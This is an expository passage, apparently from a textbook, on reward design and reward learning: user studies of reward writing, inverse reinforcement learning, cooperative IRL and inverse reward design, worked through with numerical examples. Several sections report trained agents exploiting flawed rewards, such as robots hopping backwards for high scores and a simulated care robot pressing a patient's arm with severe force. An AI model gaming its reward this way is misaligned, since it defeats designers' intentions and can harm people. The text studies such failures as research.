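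The ranking looks sensible, but the agent maximises total reward, and the best policy under P25's reward is to drink for ever and never eat. In the hardest layout of the smaller grid, food and water are nine steps apart. Suppose the agent is at the water, hungry but not thirsty. Walking to the food earns 0.3 per step, or 2.7 points. The agent can then eat for about ten steps before thirst returns, earning about 10. Walking back hungry and thirsty loses 9. The whole trip earns about 3.7 points in 28 steps, whereas staying at the water and drinking for that long would earn 0.3 per step, or 8.4. This calculation overstates the trip's value, because the agent has only a 39 per cent chance of walking nine steps without becoming thirsty.

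Most participants (83 per cent) rated how good each state was in this way, and only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up over time. P23 pointed out that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would encourage the agent to stay at the water, yet still gave that state a reward of 0.5. P23's reward failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

The study covers one small grid, and most of its experts were students working for an hour. Professionals who spend months on a robot might do better. But the participants also had advantages that a robotics engineer lacks, including having an exact measure of success and needing to choose only four numbers. Booth and colleagues think the results support treating a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, but such systematic errors also make it harder to decide what a robot should assume about its designer.

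### Rewards that suit only one learner

Trial and error can also tie a reward too closely to the algorithm used to test it. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that memorises its training data. They took the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layouts, and tested each person's rewards with three standard algorithms at fixed settings. For 15 of the 22, an earlier reward clearly beat the final one under at least one algorithm. For example, over 5,000 training runs with the DDQN algorithm, P20's first reward kept an agent free of hunger for 138,092 steps, compared with 1,031 for the final one.

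The figure of 15 includes much milder cases. The threshold was a difference of 20,000 steps, or only four steps per 200-step run. An earlier reward also had to outperform the final one under only one of the three algorithms, so a participant could count as overfitting even if the final reward was better under the other two.

In a larger computational experiment that did not depend on participants' choices, the researchers trained agents on 5,196 rewards using Q-learning, a standard method, then changed one setting at a time and compared the resulting rankings of the rewards. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of rewards the same way, −1 if they order every pair in opposite ways, and near 0 if they agree on about half the pairs. The values ranged from 0.04 to 0.12. Even at 0.12, two rankings agree on only about 56 per cent of pairs, so a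 reward's rank under one setting is almost useless for predicting its rank under another.

Part of this is unsurprising, because three of the four comparisons changed the discount factor. At 0.99, food ten steps away keeps 90 per cent of its value, while at 0.5 it keeps about a thousandth. The fourth comparison is more surprising, because it changed only the learning rate, which controls how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates. The goal stayed the same, but tau was still only 0.11.

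Comparisons between four algorithms, using only 107 rewards written by participants, gave values from −0.08 to 0.25. Most of these values were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. For two of the algorithms, the best of the 107 rewards was the simple one with no shaping.

All these scores count hunger-free steps throughout training, so they partly measure how fast an agent learns. Low agreement doesn't mean the rewards would produce equally different behaviour after unlimited training. But designers working by trial and error also judge agents after limited training, and may discard a good reward because it works badly with their algorithm.

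### Evidence since 2023

Later reviews of driving research make similar complaints. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that designers often defined the parts of a reward poorly and ignored the driving context, and it called for a framework to validate rewards. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes continued reliance on sparse or poorly shaped rewards as a widespread limitation. Neither review gives a count that can be compared with the seven out of nine that failed the crash test.

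Practitioners also struggle to recognise a good reward when someone else has written it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, showed 11 practitioners pairs of rewards for the food-and-water grid and asked them to choose the better reward in each pair. When they saw only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time, and more than half did no better than chance.

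Their success rate rose to between 93 and 95 per cent when they also saw an alignment score, which uses Kendall's tau to compare a reward's ranking of example runs with a person's. Suppose a reward gives 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A trip with a one-in-ten chance of crashing then has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked. These four options form six pairs. Most people would reverse the order of the risky trip and staying parked but agree with the reward on the other five pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Someone has to rank the examples first, and the study did not count the time this takes.

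The same score helped in a harder task. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners, all with a master's degree or doctorate, to set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. The five who worked without the score adjusted their weights 50 times on average, and agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in 20 per cent of attempts. The six who saw the score made 44 adjustments on average, and their agents landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts. The groups were very small, and the reported spread for the unaided group is possible only if one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four people's rewards almost never did. Participants also could not train an agent and watch it before submitting their weights, as designers normally would.

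With enough time and expertise, people can write rewards that produce excellent performance. GT Sophy, an agent that outraced top human players of the video game Gran Turismo, learned from a reward that reinforcement-learning experts and game designers had refined over time. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, which has eight parts. The agent earns reward for progress along the track and for gaining places. It loses reward for leaving the course, hitting a wall, touching another car, causing a collision, steering sharply and changing steering direction too often. The penalty for causing a collision requires a rule for deciding who was at fault and grows with the square of the difference in velocity.

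Even this reward may not be the best possible. Ma and colleagues compared rewards that a language model wrote for the same game and found no strong relationship between similarity to the expert reward and racing performance.

Rewards for humanoid robots often have even more terms. According to *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), designers have often used more than 20, which makes the weights hard to tune, although fewer than ten can be enough for robust walking. Designers still usually work by trial and error. *RDA* (2026) gives an example in which a human-designed reward gets a humanoid to reach a box but not to complete the delivery.

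Published rewards can also contain loopholes that affect other researchers who use them. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined the rewards in HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for humanoid robots. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75 per cent of the available reward for walking or crawling, and the two researchers who rated them judged all nine unnatural. To check that the result was not an artefact of training, the team scripted one robot to hop while facing backwards and another to rock in place, and both achieved comparable scores.

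The team found a more worrying case in a simulated care task, where a robot has to scratch a patient's itch. A robot trained on a reward written by a language model also scored well on the reward supplied with the task, even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

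## How can a robot infer what a person wants from what they do?

People can often do a task well without being able to write a reward for it. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wrote that they could both drive competently but did not believe they could confidently write a reward function for driving well. People who teach a young adult to drive also demonstrate how to do it rather than write a reward function.

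Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the reward that would explain a person's behaviour. A reward carries over to new situations better than the demonstrated actions do, because the robot can use it to make a new plan. Traffic, for example, is different each time, so a car that repeated an expert's exact movements would soon hit something.

### Which rewards would explain the behaviour?

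Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formulated the problem mathematically in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Suppose the robot knows how its environment works, sees what a person does in every state, and assumes that the person always acts optimally. Ng and Russell worked out the full set of rewards for which the person's behavior would be optimal.

Write R for the list of rewards, one per state, and label the person's action in every state a₁, even if it is "left" in one place and "right" in another. The matrix P₁ holds the probabilities of moving between states under a₁, and Pₐ holds them for some other action a. The person's expected total from each state, V, is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever state comes next:

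V = R + γP₁V, so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R

Here I is the identity matrix and γ is the discount factor. The person's behaviour is optimal if no other action leads, on average, to states that are worth more. In every state, P₁V must therefore be at least as large as PₐV, which gives

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

Suppose the man who asked for tea has only two rooms, a kitchen and a study. He goes from the kitchen to the study and stays there. In either room, the alternative action leads to the kitchen. Starting in the kitchen differs from starting in the study by only one step, so the condition reduces to R(study) ≥ R(kitchen). Rewards of 1 for the study and 0 for the kitchen satisfy it, and so do 1,000 and −3, or 5 and 5. Even 0 and 0 satisfy it, because under an all-zero reward every way of behaving is equally good.

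Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and proposed preferring rewards that make the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by as much as possible. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, this rule gives the study 1 and the kitchen −1. It rules out the all-zero reward, and a computer can apply it efficiently by linear programming. But the rule is only a convention, since nothing the man did shows that he dislikes the kitchen.

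### Doing as well as the person without knowing the reward

Abbeel and Ng found a way to avoid choosing the correct reward. They assumed that the person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, as in the delivery example. The expected total of a policy π is then

w · μ(π), where μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

The vector μ(π) contains the policy's average feature counts, with later steps discounted. If the robot's counts equal the person's, the two earn the same total whatever the weights are. If the counts are merely close, the totals are close too. The robot finds such a policy in four steps:

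1. Start with any policy and compute its average feature counts.
2. Find the weights under which the person outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is smaller than a chosen tolerance, ε.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

When the procedure stops, at least one policy in the collection is within ε of the person's performance under the true weights. The designer can inspect the policies and pick one, or the robot can choose one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring its average counts close to the person's.

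Abbeel and Ng proved that the procedure always stops, and calculated how many demonstrations would be enough. With k features and an allowed failure probability of δ, the number is

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

For ten features, a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible total and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the guarantee requires about 12,000 demonstrations. This is a worst-case figure, but it shows how weak the guarantee is for someone who plans to demonstrate a task a few times.

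The guarantee also depends on the list of features. If the true reward includes something the features do not measure, the possible loss grows in proportion to the largest error this causes in any state, which could be very large for an unlisted hazard like lava. Matching the person's counts also only makes sense where the robot can achieve the same counts. In a new place, it may need the weights to decide how to trade one feature against another.

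### Probabilities for imperfect people

Real demonstrators are inconsistent. If a driver takes the motorway on Monday and a slower back road on Tuesday, no reward makes both choices best unless it treats the two roads as equally good. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by predicting a probability for every possible route. Many sets of probabilities would match the driver's average feature counts. They chose the one with the highest entropy, which means that it favours no route more than the matching requires. The result is a simple formula for the probability of a trajectory ξ:

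P(ξ | w) = exp(r(ξ; w)) / Σ exp(r(ξ′; w))

The sum runs over all the trajectories the person could have taken. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. Many later methods multiply the reward by a rationality parameter, β. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the best option.

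To learn the weights, the robot compares the person's average feature counts with the counts its current weights predict, and shifts each weight in proportion to the difference. Suppose Alice drives Rob herself and has two routes to the target. Route A has four steps on dirt and route B has two steps on grass, so their counts of dirt, grass and lava are (4, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0). She takes A on 88 trips out of 100, which gives average counts of (3.52, 0.24, 0). If all the weights start at zero, Rob predicts an even split and average counts of (2, 1, 0). The differences are 1.52, −0.76 and 0, so Rob raises the weight for dirt, lowers the weight for grass and leaves the weight for lava unchanged.

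The learning stops when the predicted share for route A reaches 88 per cent, with weights of about (0.4, −0.2, 0). Rob's predictions are now exactly right, but its weight for dirt is positive. Acting on these weights, Rob would choose a ten-step dirt path over a four-step one. Alice's real weights might be −1 for dirt and −3 for grass, which also predict 88 per cent. With only two routes, the data determine only the difference between the routes' totals, which is 2 points in A's favour under either set of weights.

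More varied data narrow down what a person might want. Ziebart and colleagues used GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, collected over 12 weeks and covering more than 100,000 miles. Their map had over 300,000 road segments, and they described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of local road and the number of hard left turns. They trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the other 7,403. Given a start and a destination, the model predicted a route that shared, on average, 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4 per cent, and the best competing inverse reinforcement learning method gave 77.7 per cent.

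The improvement over the other IRL method is small, and the test measured prediction in the same city, so the result is weak evidence that the learned weights capture the drivers' reasons. Ziebart and colleagues also found a fault in methods that assign probabilities to each turn separately. Suppose three routes are equally good, but two of them begin with the same turn. A turn-by-turn model gives the route that branches off alone a probability of 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent each. The model of whole routes gives each route a probability of one third.

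Their method assumes that chance events have little effect on how people behave. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, handles random outcomes properly. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

### Keeping several candidates

All these methods end with one set of weights or one policy. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a typical problem contains too little information to justify a single answer. They gave the example of an expert who keeps circulating among a few states. A high reward at any one of three of those states would explain the behaviour. They therefore kept a probability for every candidate reward and updated it using Bayes' rule:

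P(w | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | w) × P(w)

P(w) is the prior, and P(behaviour | w) is the chance that a person with reward w would have acted as they did.

Suppose Rob considers three candidates for Alice's weights, equally likely at first, and sees her take route A once. With β = 1, the chance that she would take A under w₁ is e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶), or 0.881. Rob works out the same chance for the other candidates, then divides each by the sum of the three:

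| Candidate | Weights (dirt, grass, lava) | Total for A | Total for B | Chance of taking A | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | −1, −3, 0 | −4 | −6 | 0.881 | 0.468 |
| w₂ | −1, −3, −5 | −4 | −6 | 0.881 | 0.468 |
| w₃ | −1, −1, 0 | −4 | −2 | 0.119 | 0.063 |

Rob now has good evidence that Alice dislikes grass, because w₃ has become unlikely. It has no evidence about lava. Lava is harmless under w₁ and subtracts 5 points a step under w₂, but neither route contains any, so both predict her choice equally well. After ten trips along route A, w₃ would have a probability of about one in a billion, while w₁ and w₂ would still be equally likely.

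The strength of the evidence about grass depends on β. If Rob treats Alice as much less reliable, with β = 0.1, one trip along route A leaves w₃ at 0.29. A wrong value of β, or a wrong model of how people choose, can make the robot infer the wrong reward.

Ramachandran and Amir also proved that a robot that will get no further evidence can maximize its expected total reward by planning with the average of the candidate rewards, weighted by the posterior. This works because the total for any policy is a weighted sum of the rewards along the way. For Rob, the average weights are −1 for dirt, −2.87 for grass and −2.34 for lava. The lava figure comes entirely from the prior. If w₂ had given lava a weight of −50, the average would be −23.4, though Alice would have driven the same way.

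The calculation takes a minute by hand with three candidates, but when every state has its own unknown reward, the robot has to sample. It starts from a random reward and repeatedly considers a small change, which it accepts or rejects according to how much more or less probable the new reward is. Over many steps, it visits probable rewards more often than improbable ones. Most of the computation goes into finding the best policy for each reward it considers. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, reduces this work by keeping the current best policy until a change of reward makes it suboptimal. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) made each step require much less computation and extended this kind of sampling to continuous state spaces.

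Researchers have also recently questioned the assumption that each candidate reward function gives one fixed number to each state and action. A robot handling a fragile object may get different results from the same grip. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that methods based on average total reward can miss the difference between a steady reward and a variable one with the same mean. Their method compares the full distribution of total reward, which makes it better suited to learning from people who care about risk.

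### What behaviour cannot reveal

Rob's uncertainty about lava is an example of partial identifiability, which means that several rewards fit the evidence equally well. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly how much ambiguity remains under the most common models of how people act. Some changes to a reward leave behaviour the same everywhere, and others do so only in a particular environment:

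| Change to the reward | Why behaviour stays the same | Can it matter in a new environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything by the same positive number | All totals grow in proportion | No, for a robot that takes the best plan |
| Add a potential-based bonus | The bonus shifts the value of every action in a state equally | No |
| Move reward between the possible results of an action, keeping the average | Only the average affects the choice | Yes, if the probabilities change |
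| Change the reward for something the available options never affected | It adds the same amount to every option | Yes, if new options differ in it |

Multiplying the reward also affects how the robot interprets people who make mistakes. Doubling every reward and halving β predicts exactly the same choices, so the robot cannot tell from behaviour alone whether someone has strong preferences or makes reliable decisions.

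The third row of the table is less obvious. Suppose Rob slides off an icy path half the time. If the reward is −2 for sliding and 0 for staying on the path, the average is −1. The average is also −1 if the reward is +4 for sliding and −6 for staying on the path, so Alice would behave the same way under either reward. In a colder garden, where Rob slides nine times out of ten, the averages become −1.8 and +3, and Rob would seek out the ice under the second reward.

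If the environment stays the same, most of this ambiguity is harmless, because any reward that leads to the same best plan will give the robot the right plan, even if the reward itself is wrong. The all-zero reward is an exception, because it explains Alice's driving without giving Rob any reason to imitate it. Skalse and Abate likewise distinguish between imitating someone, which doesn't require knowing their true preferences, and understanding what they want, which does.

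Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a way to measure how much the ambiguity matters for a particular use. The robot first collects every reward consistent with the evidence. It then finds each plan's largest loss under any of those rewards and chooses the plan with the smallest such loss. Lazzati and Metelli call this minimum the uninformativeness of the evidence for the task.

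Suppose Alice never makes mistakes, so her choice of route A rules out w₃. The uninformativeness for choosing between A and B again is then zero, since A is best under both remaining candidates. Now suppose B is closed, and Rob finds a new route C with two steps on dirt and one on lava.

| Candidate | Total for A | Total for C | Loss from taking A | Loss from taking C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ (lava harmless) | −4 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
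| w₂ (lava costs 5) | −4 | −7 | 0 | 3 |

If Rob has to commit to one route, it should take A and accept a possible loss of 2. According to Lazzati and Metelli, most existing methods would instead pick one of the matching rewards arbitrarily and plan as if it were correct. If Rob picked w₁, it would drive into the lava.

Their rule is less cautious than it looks, though. If Rob can choose at random, the rule has it take C 40 per cent of the time, which reduces the worst expected loss to 1.2. With a lava penalty of 100 in w₂, Rob would still take C on 2 per cent of trips. The rule treats a needless detour as a loss of the same kind as damage, so whether it suits a robot depends on how much the designer minds each.

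Better evidence would help more than a better rule. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 result by Cao and co-authors that combining demonstrations from several environments can reduce the ambiguity. If Alice herself faced a choice between A and C and took A, the probability of w₂ would rise from 0.468 to 0.88. But someone has to think of lava before they can collect this evidence, just as they do when testing a written reward.

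### When the person knows the robot is learning

All the methods so far assume that the person is doing their own tasks while the robot watches. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) identified two problems with this. First, if a robot learns that someone wants coffee in the morning and adopts their reward as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself. That is easy to correct by having the robot pursue the person's reward on the person's behalf. The harder problem is that making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone how to make it. A good teacher would also explain the steps, show where the spare beans are and say what to do if the pot is left on the heat.

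They therefore described the situation as a game with two players, a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. At each step, both see the state of the world, choose an action and observe what the other did. Nobody has to add a separate reward for teaching or asking questions. The person gains by teaching and the robot by learning, because a better-informed robot gets more reward for both of them.

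In one example, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. She goes first and can make two items. The robot, which doesn't know θ, can then make 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that θ is below 0.5, guesses 0.25 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but the robot concludes that she values both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

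She should make one of each whenever 51 of each item are worth more to her than 92 of her favourite, that is, when θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. Someone who maximised only her own immediate reward would make one of each only if θ were exactly a half. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to depart from expert behaviour to teach the robot. A robot that assumes every demonstration is optimal may therefore misjudge what these users want.

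They also tested teaching in a simulated grid world with several areas of high reward. The expert demonstrator went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. The teaching demonstrator chose a path that scored well and had feature counts close to those the robot would expect from someone with the true reward. In one example with two good areas, it visited both. Across 500 randomly chosen rewards, with either 3 or 10 features, robots lost less reward when they learned from the teaching demonstrations than from the expert ones. The robots did best when they assumed the demonstrator was moderately reliable. They learned nothing if they assumed random behaviour, and if they assumed perfection, too many different rewards predicted the same path.

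The demonstrators in these tests were programs, so the results show what good teaching could achieve but not whether people would teach that way. The mathematics also assumes that the person and the robot can agree on a joint strategy in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept is infeasible. They proved that finding the best joint strategy reduces to a standard planning problem under uncertainty, in which the robot needs to track only the state of the world and its own posterior. This is far easier to solve than a general game with hidden information, but *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that exact solutions are still hard to find in practice. It adds that an ordinary demonstration may be easier for the person, who would otherwise have to think about both the task and how the robot learns. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) tries to make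 the game more realistic by using models of human thinking from cognitive science.

If Alice is cooperating with the robot, she could drive up to some lava and turn away. This would be an inefficient way to reach the target, but it would clearly show the robot that it should avoid lava.

### Other behaviour as evidence

Demonstrations are only one source of evidence about what people want. In the tea example, the woman in the armchair might push the robot's arm away from her lap, tell it to keep off the rug or switch it off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that a robot can interpret all of these in the same way, as choices. To do so, it needs a set C of options that the person could have chosen from, and a rule ψ, called the grounding function, that translates each option into robot behaviour. The chance of choosing option c is then

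P(c | r) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum covers every option c′ in C. If an option could lead to several trajectories, the robot uses their average reward. For a demonstration, the options are all the possible trajectories, and the formula is the same as Ziebart and colleagues' with β added.

| What the person does | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
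| Compares two trajectories | The two trajectories | The trajectory itself |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every push they could have made | The planned motion, smoothly bent to follow the push |
| Switches the robot off | Switching off or doing nothing | Stopping there, or carrying on as planned |
| Gives an instruction | Every instruction they could have given | Any trajectory that obeys it |
| Praises or punishes | Praise or punishment | What the robot did, or what the person had expected |
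| Leaves a room in some state | Every state the room could be in | The past actions that would have led to it |
| Writes a reward | Every reward they could have written | What the robot does in training under that reward |

A robot can learn more from an instruction by considering what the person could have said but didn't. A robot that never moves would obey "Do not go into the water." But if the person had wanted the robot to stay still, they would probably have said so, so the robot can infer that they want it to go somewhere. It can reason similarly about the state of a room. If a carpet lies across the shortest way to the door and has no footprints on it, people have probably been avoiding it, and the robot should too.

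A comparison has a practical advantage over a demonstration because nobody has to carry out either option. Rob could show Alice routes A and C on a screen and ask which she prefers. Rob would learn exactly as much from her answer as from watching her choose between them on the ground.

Switching Rob off can be even more informative. Suppose reaching the target is worth 10, and Alice presses the button as soon as Rob sets off along route C. Stopping is worth 0, while carrying on would be worth 8 if lava is harmless (w₁) and 3 if it reduces the reward by 5 (w₂). With β = 1, the chance of her pressing the button is about 0.0003 under w₁ and 0.047 under w₂. If the two were equally likely before, the probability of w₂ is now 0.99. But she was unlikely to press the button under either, which suggests that she minds lava more than w₁ or w₂ implies.

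The robot can combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each kind, provided the person's choices are independent once the reward is fixed. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative kind of feedback when the robot knew little, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning. They also suggest treating the person's choice of which kind of feedback to give as evidence, because someone who switches the robot off has decided that a push or a word of advice would not be enough.

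The robot usually has to guess what options the person had, and the main risk is guessing wrong. If the woman in the armchair could not reach the robot's arm, the robot can learn nothing about her lap from her failure to push the arm away. Comparisons avoid this problem because the robot presents the options.

A written reward is one of the less obvious entries in the table because it looks like an order for the robot to carry out. Jeon and colleagues interpret it as the designer's choice from all the rewards she could have written, and assume she is more likely to choose one that produces good behaviour in the environments where she tries it. When Alice writes a reward that keeps Rob on the dirt path, Rob can learn from it in much the same way as from watching her drive there.

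## How does inverse reward design read a written reward as evidence?

Alice's reward gives lava a weight of zero. She might have meant that lava is harmless, or she might never have thought about it, and the weight would be zero in both cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed inverse reward design (IRD) for this situation. The robot judges each weight by the difference it made in the environment where the designer tried out her reward, and learns nothing from a weight that made no difference there.

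### The problem and its central assumption

In the reward design problem described earlier, the designer knows the true reward and has to choose a proxy. In IRD, the robot knows the proxy and has to work out the true reward. Formally, the robot starts with five things:

- a set of candidates for the true reward
- the training environment the designer had in mind
- the set of proxies she could have written
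- a model of how the robot behaves in that environment under each proxy
- the proxy she actually wrote

The solution is a posterior over the candidates.

The robot therefore needs both the weights and a map or simulation of the places where the designer tested it, because the same weights can be strong evidence after one set of tests and no evidence after another. The candidates and the proxies can be different kinds of reward, as Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) point out in *Active Inverse Reward Design*. For example, Alice may have written weights for dirt and grass only, while Rob considers candidates that also have a weight for lava.

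The central assumption is that the better a proxy makes the robot behave in the training environment, as measured by the true reward, the more likely the designer is to write it. Her weights need not be close to the true ones. A proxy with a very wrong weight for lava is as likely as one with the right weight if both make the robot drive the same way in that environment.

A simpler approach, treating the written weights as the true ones plus random error, can make Rob confident about the wrong thing. In the earlier example, the three candidates' weights for dirt, grass and lava are (−1, −3, 0) for w₁, (−1, −3, −5) for w₂ and (−1, −1, 0) for w₃. Suppose Alice writes w₁, and Rob assumes that each weight contains a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. Starting from equal odds, Rob would give w₁ a probability of 0.61, w₃ 0.37 and w₂ 0.03. It would be almost certain that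 lava's weight is not −5 yet quite unsure about the weight for grass, even though Alice tested her reward on grass and never on lava.

### How IRD differs from learning by watching

Inverse reinforcement learning also infers a hidden reward, but from behaviour. In IRD, the robot observes only the reward Alice wrote. It computes how it would behave under that reward in the training environment, and assumes Alice chose the reward because she wanted roughly that behaviour.

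Reading a written reward as evidence is useful when a designer can recognise good behaviour but would struggle to demonstrate it. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) applied the approach to a seven-jointed robot arm that had to keep clear of fragile objects and a person. A written reward can also apply to more situations than a demonstration. If Alice drives from the gate to the target, Rob sees one trajectory, but it can use her written reward to decide what to do from anywhere in the garden.

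Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the two methods as complementary. A designer could write a reward and then demonstrate the parts of the task she found hard to put into numbers.

### The probability of writing a particular reward

We can express the assumption as a formula by considering what the robot does in the training environment when given a proxy w̃. We write μ(w̃) for the average feature counts of that behaviour, such as the average number of steps on dirt. If the true weights are w, the behaviour is worth w · μ(w̃) to the designer.

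A perfect designer would always write the proxy with the highest value of w · μ(w̃). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a real designer only tends to do so:

P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w · μ(w̃)) / Z(w)

This formula is called the observation model. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably she picks a good proxy, and Z(w) is the normalising constant, which makes the probabilities of all the proxies add up to 1:

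Z(w) = Σ exp(β w · μ(w̃′))

The sum runs over every proxy w̃′ that she could have written. If the proxies form a continuous range, an integral replaces the sum. Jeon and colleagues use the same choice formula for other kinds of feedback. Here, the options are the possible proxies.

Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

P(w | w̃) ∝ exp(β w · μ(w̃)) / Z(w) × P(w)

The true weights w appear in both the numerator and the normalising constant. The numerator measures how good the robot's behaviour would be if w were the true reward, while the constant measures how good the behaviour could have been under all the proxies the designer might have written.

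### What Rob learns from Alice's reward

As before, the training environment has two routes to the target, route A with four steps on dirt and route B with two steps on grass. Alice writes w₁. Suppose that she could have written any of the three candidates, that Rob always takes the best route under the reward it has, and that β = 1. Rob would take route A under w₁ or w₂ and route B under w₃.

If w₁ is the true reward, route A is worth −4 and route B is worth −6. Two of the three proxies lead to A and one leads to B, so the chance of Alice writing w₁ is

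e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) = 0.468

If w₃ is the true reward, route B is worth −2, and a designer who wanted good results would probably have written w₃. The chance of her writing w₁ is then

e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁴ + e⁻²) = 0.107

Rob starts with equal odds, so it divides each chance by the sum of all three:

| True reward | Worth of A | Worth of B | Chance of writing w₁ | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
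| w₁ | −4 | −6 | 0.468 | 0.449 |
| w₂ | −4 | −6 | 0.468 | 0.449 |
| w₃ | −4 | −2 | 0.107 | 0.102 |

Rob now has fairly good evidence that Alice dislikes grass. It has learned nothing about lava from the zero she wrote, even though that zero matches w₁ and contradicts w₂. A penalty of 5 points would have produced the same driving, so Alice had no reason to prefer one number to the other.

Now suppose Alice does think of lava, writes −5 for it and sends Rob out with w₂. In the training environment, w₂ produces the same behaviour as w₁, so Rob ends up with exactly the same posterior and ignores her warning, just as it ignored her oversight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this, saying that the robot should treat two such rewards as equally likely whichever one the designer wrote. Alice's warning can affect the posterior only if she includes lava in the training environment.

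*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) uses a version of the observation model that covers several training environments, adding up the true reward that a proxy earns in all of them before taking the exponential. Suppose Alice also tests her reward in a second garden, where the choice is between route A and route C, which has two steps on dirt and one on lava. She watches Rob cross the lava under w₁ and still keeps that reward. The posterior becomes 0.827 for w₁, 0.050 for w₂ and 0.123 for w₃. The zero for lava is now strong evidence that Alice doesn't mind lava, because a designer who did would probably have changed it.

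These examples assume a perfect planner, as Ratner and colleagues do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that the designer expects a slightly unreliable robot, which chooses routes with the probabilities from maximum entropy IRL. This robot would take route A on about 88 per cent of trips under w₁ and about 12 per cent under w₃. The proxies then differ less in their results, so Alice's choice between them is weaker evidence. In the garden without lava, the posteriors become 0.428, 0.428 and 0.144.

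### What a larger β changes

A larger β means that Rob trusts Alice more as a designer. With the perfect planner and the original two routes, the posteriors are:

| β | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 0.348 | 0.348 | 0.304 |
| 1 | 0.449 | 0.449 | 0.102 |
| 2 | 0.491 | 0.491 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.00005 |

At β = 0, Rob assumes that Alice picked a proxy at random, so it learns nothing from her choice. As β grows, w₃ becomes almost impossible, but w₁ and w₂ remain equally likely at every value of β. Even if Rob trusted Alice completely, it would become certain about grass but learn nothing about lava.

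Jeon and colleagues explain that evidence from a perfectly reliable person becomes a set of constraints. The robot can rule out any candidate for the true reward under which a different proxy would have produced better behaviour. Mindermann and colleagues point out that if the designer is perfectly rational, the robot learns only which proxy works best in training, not how she would rank the others.

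### Why the normalising constant matters

In the example, route A consists of four steps on dirt, and all three candidates have a weight of −1 for dirt, so the route is worth −4 whichever candidate is true. If Rob left out Z(w), all three candidates would have the same score and the posterior would stay at one third for each.

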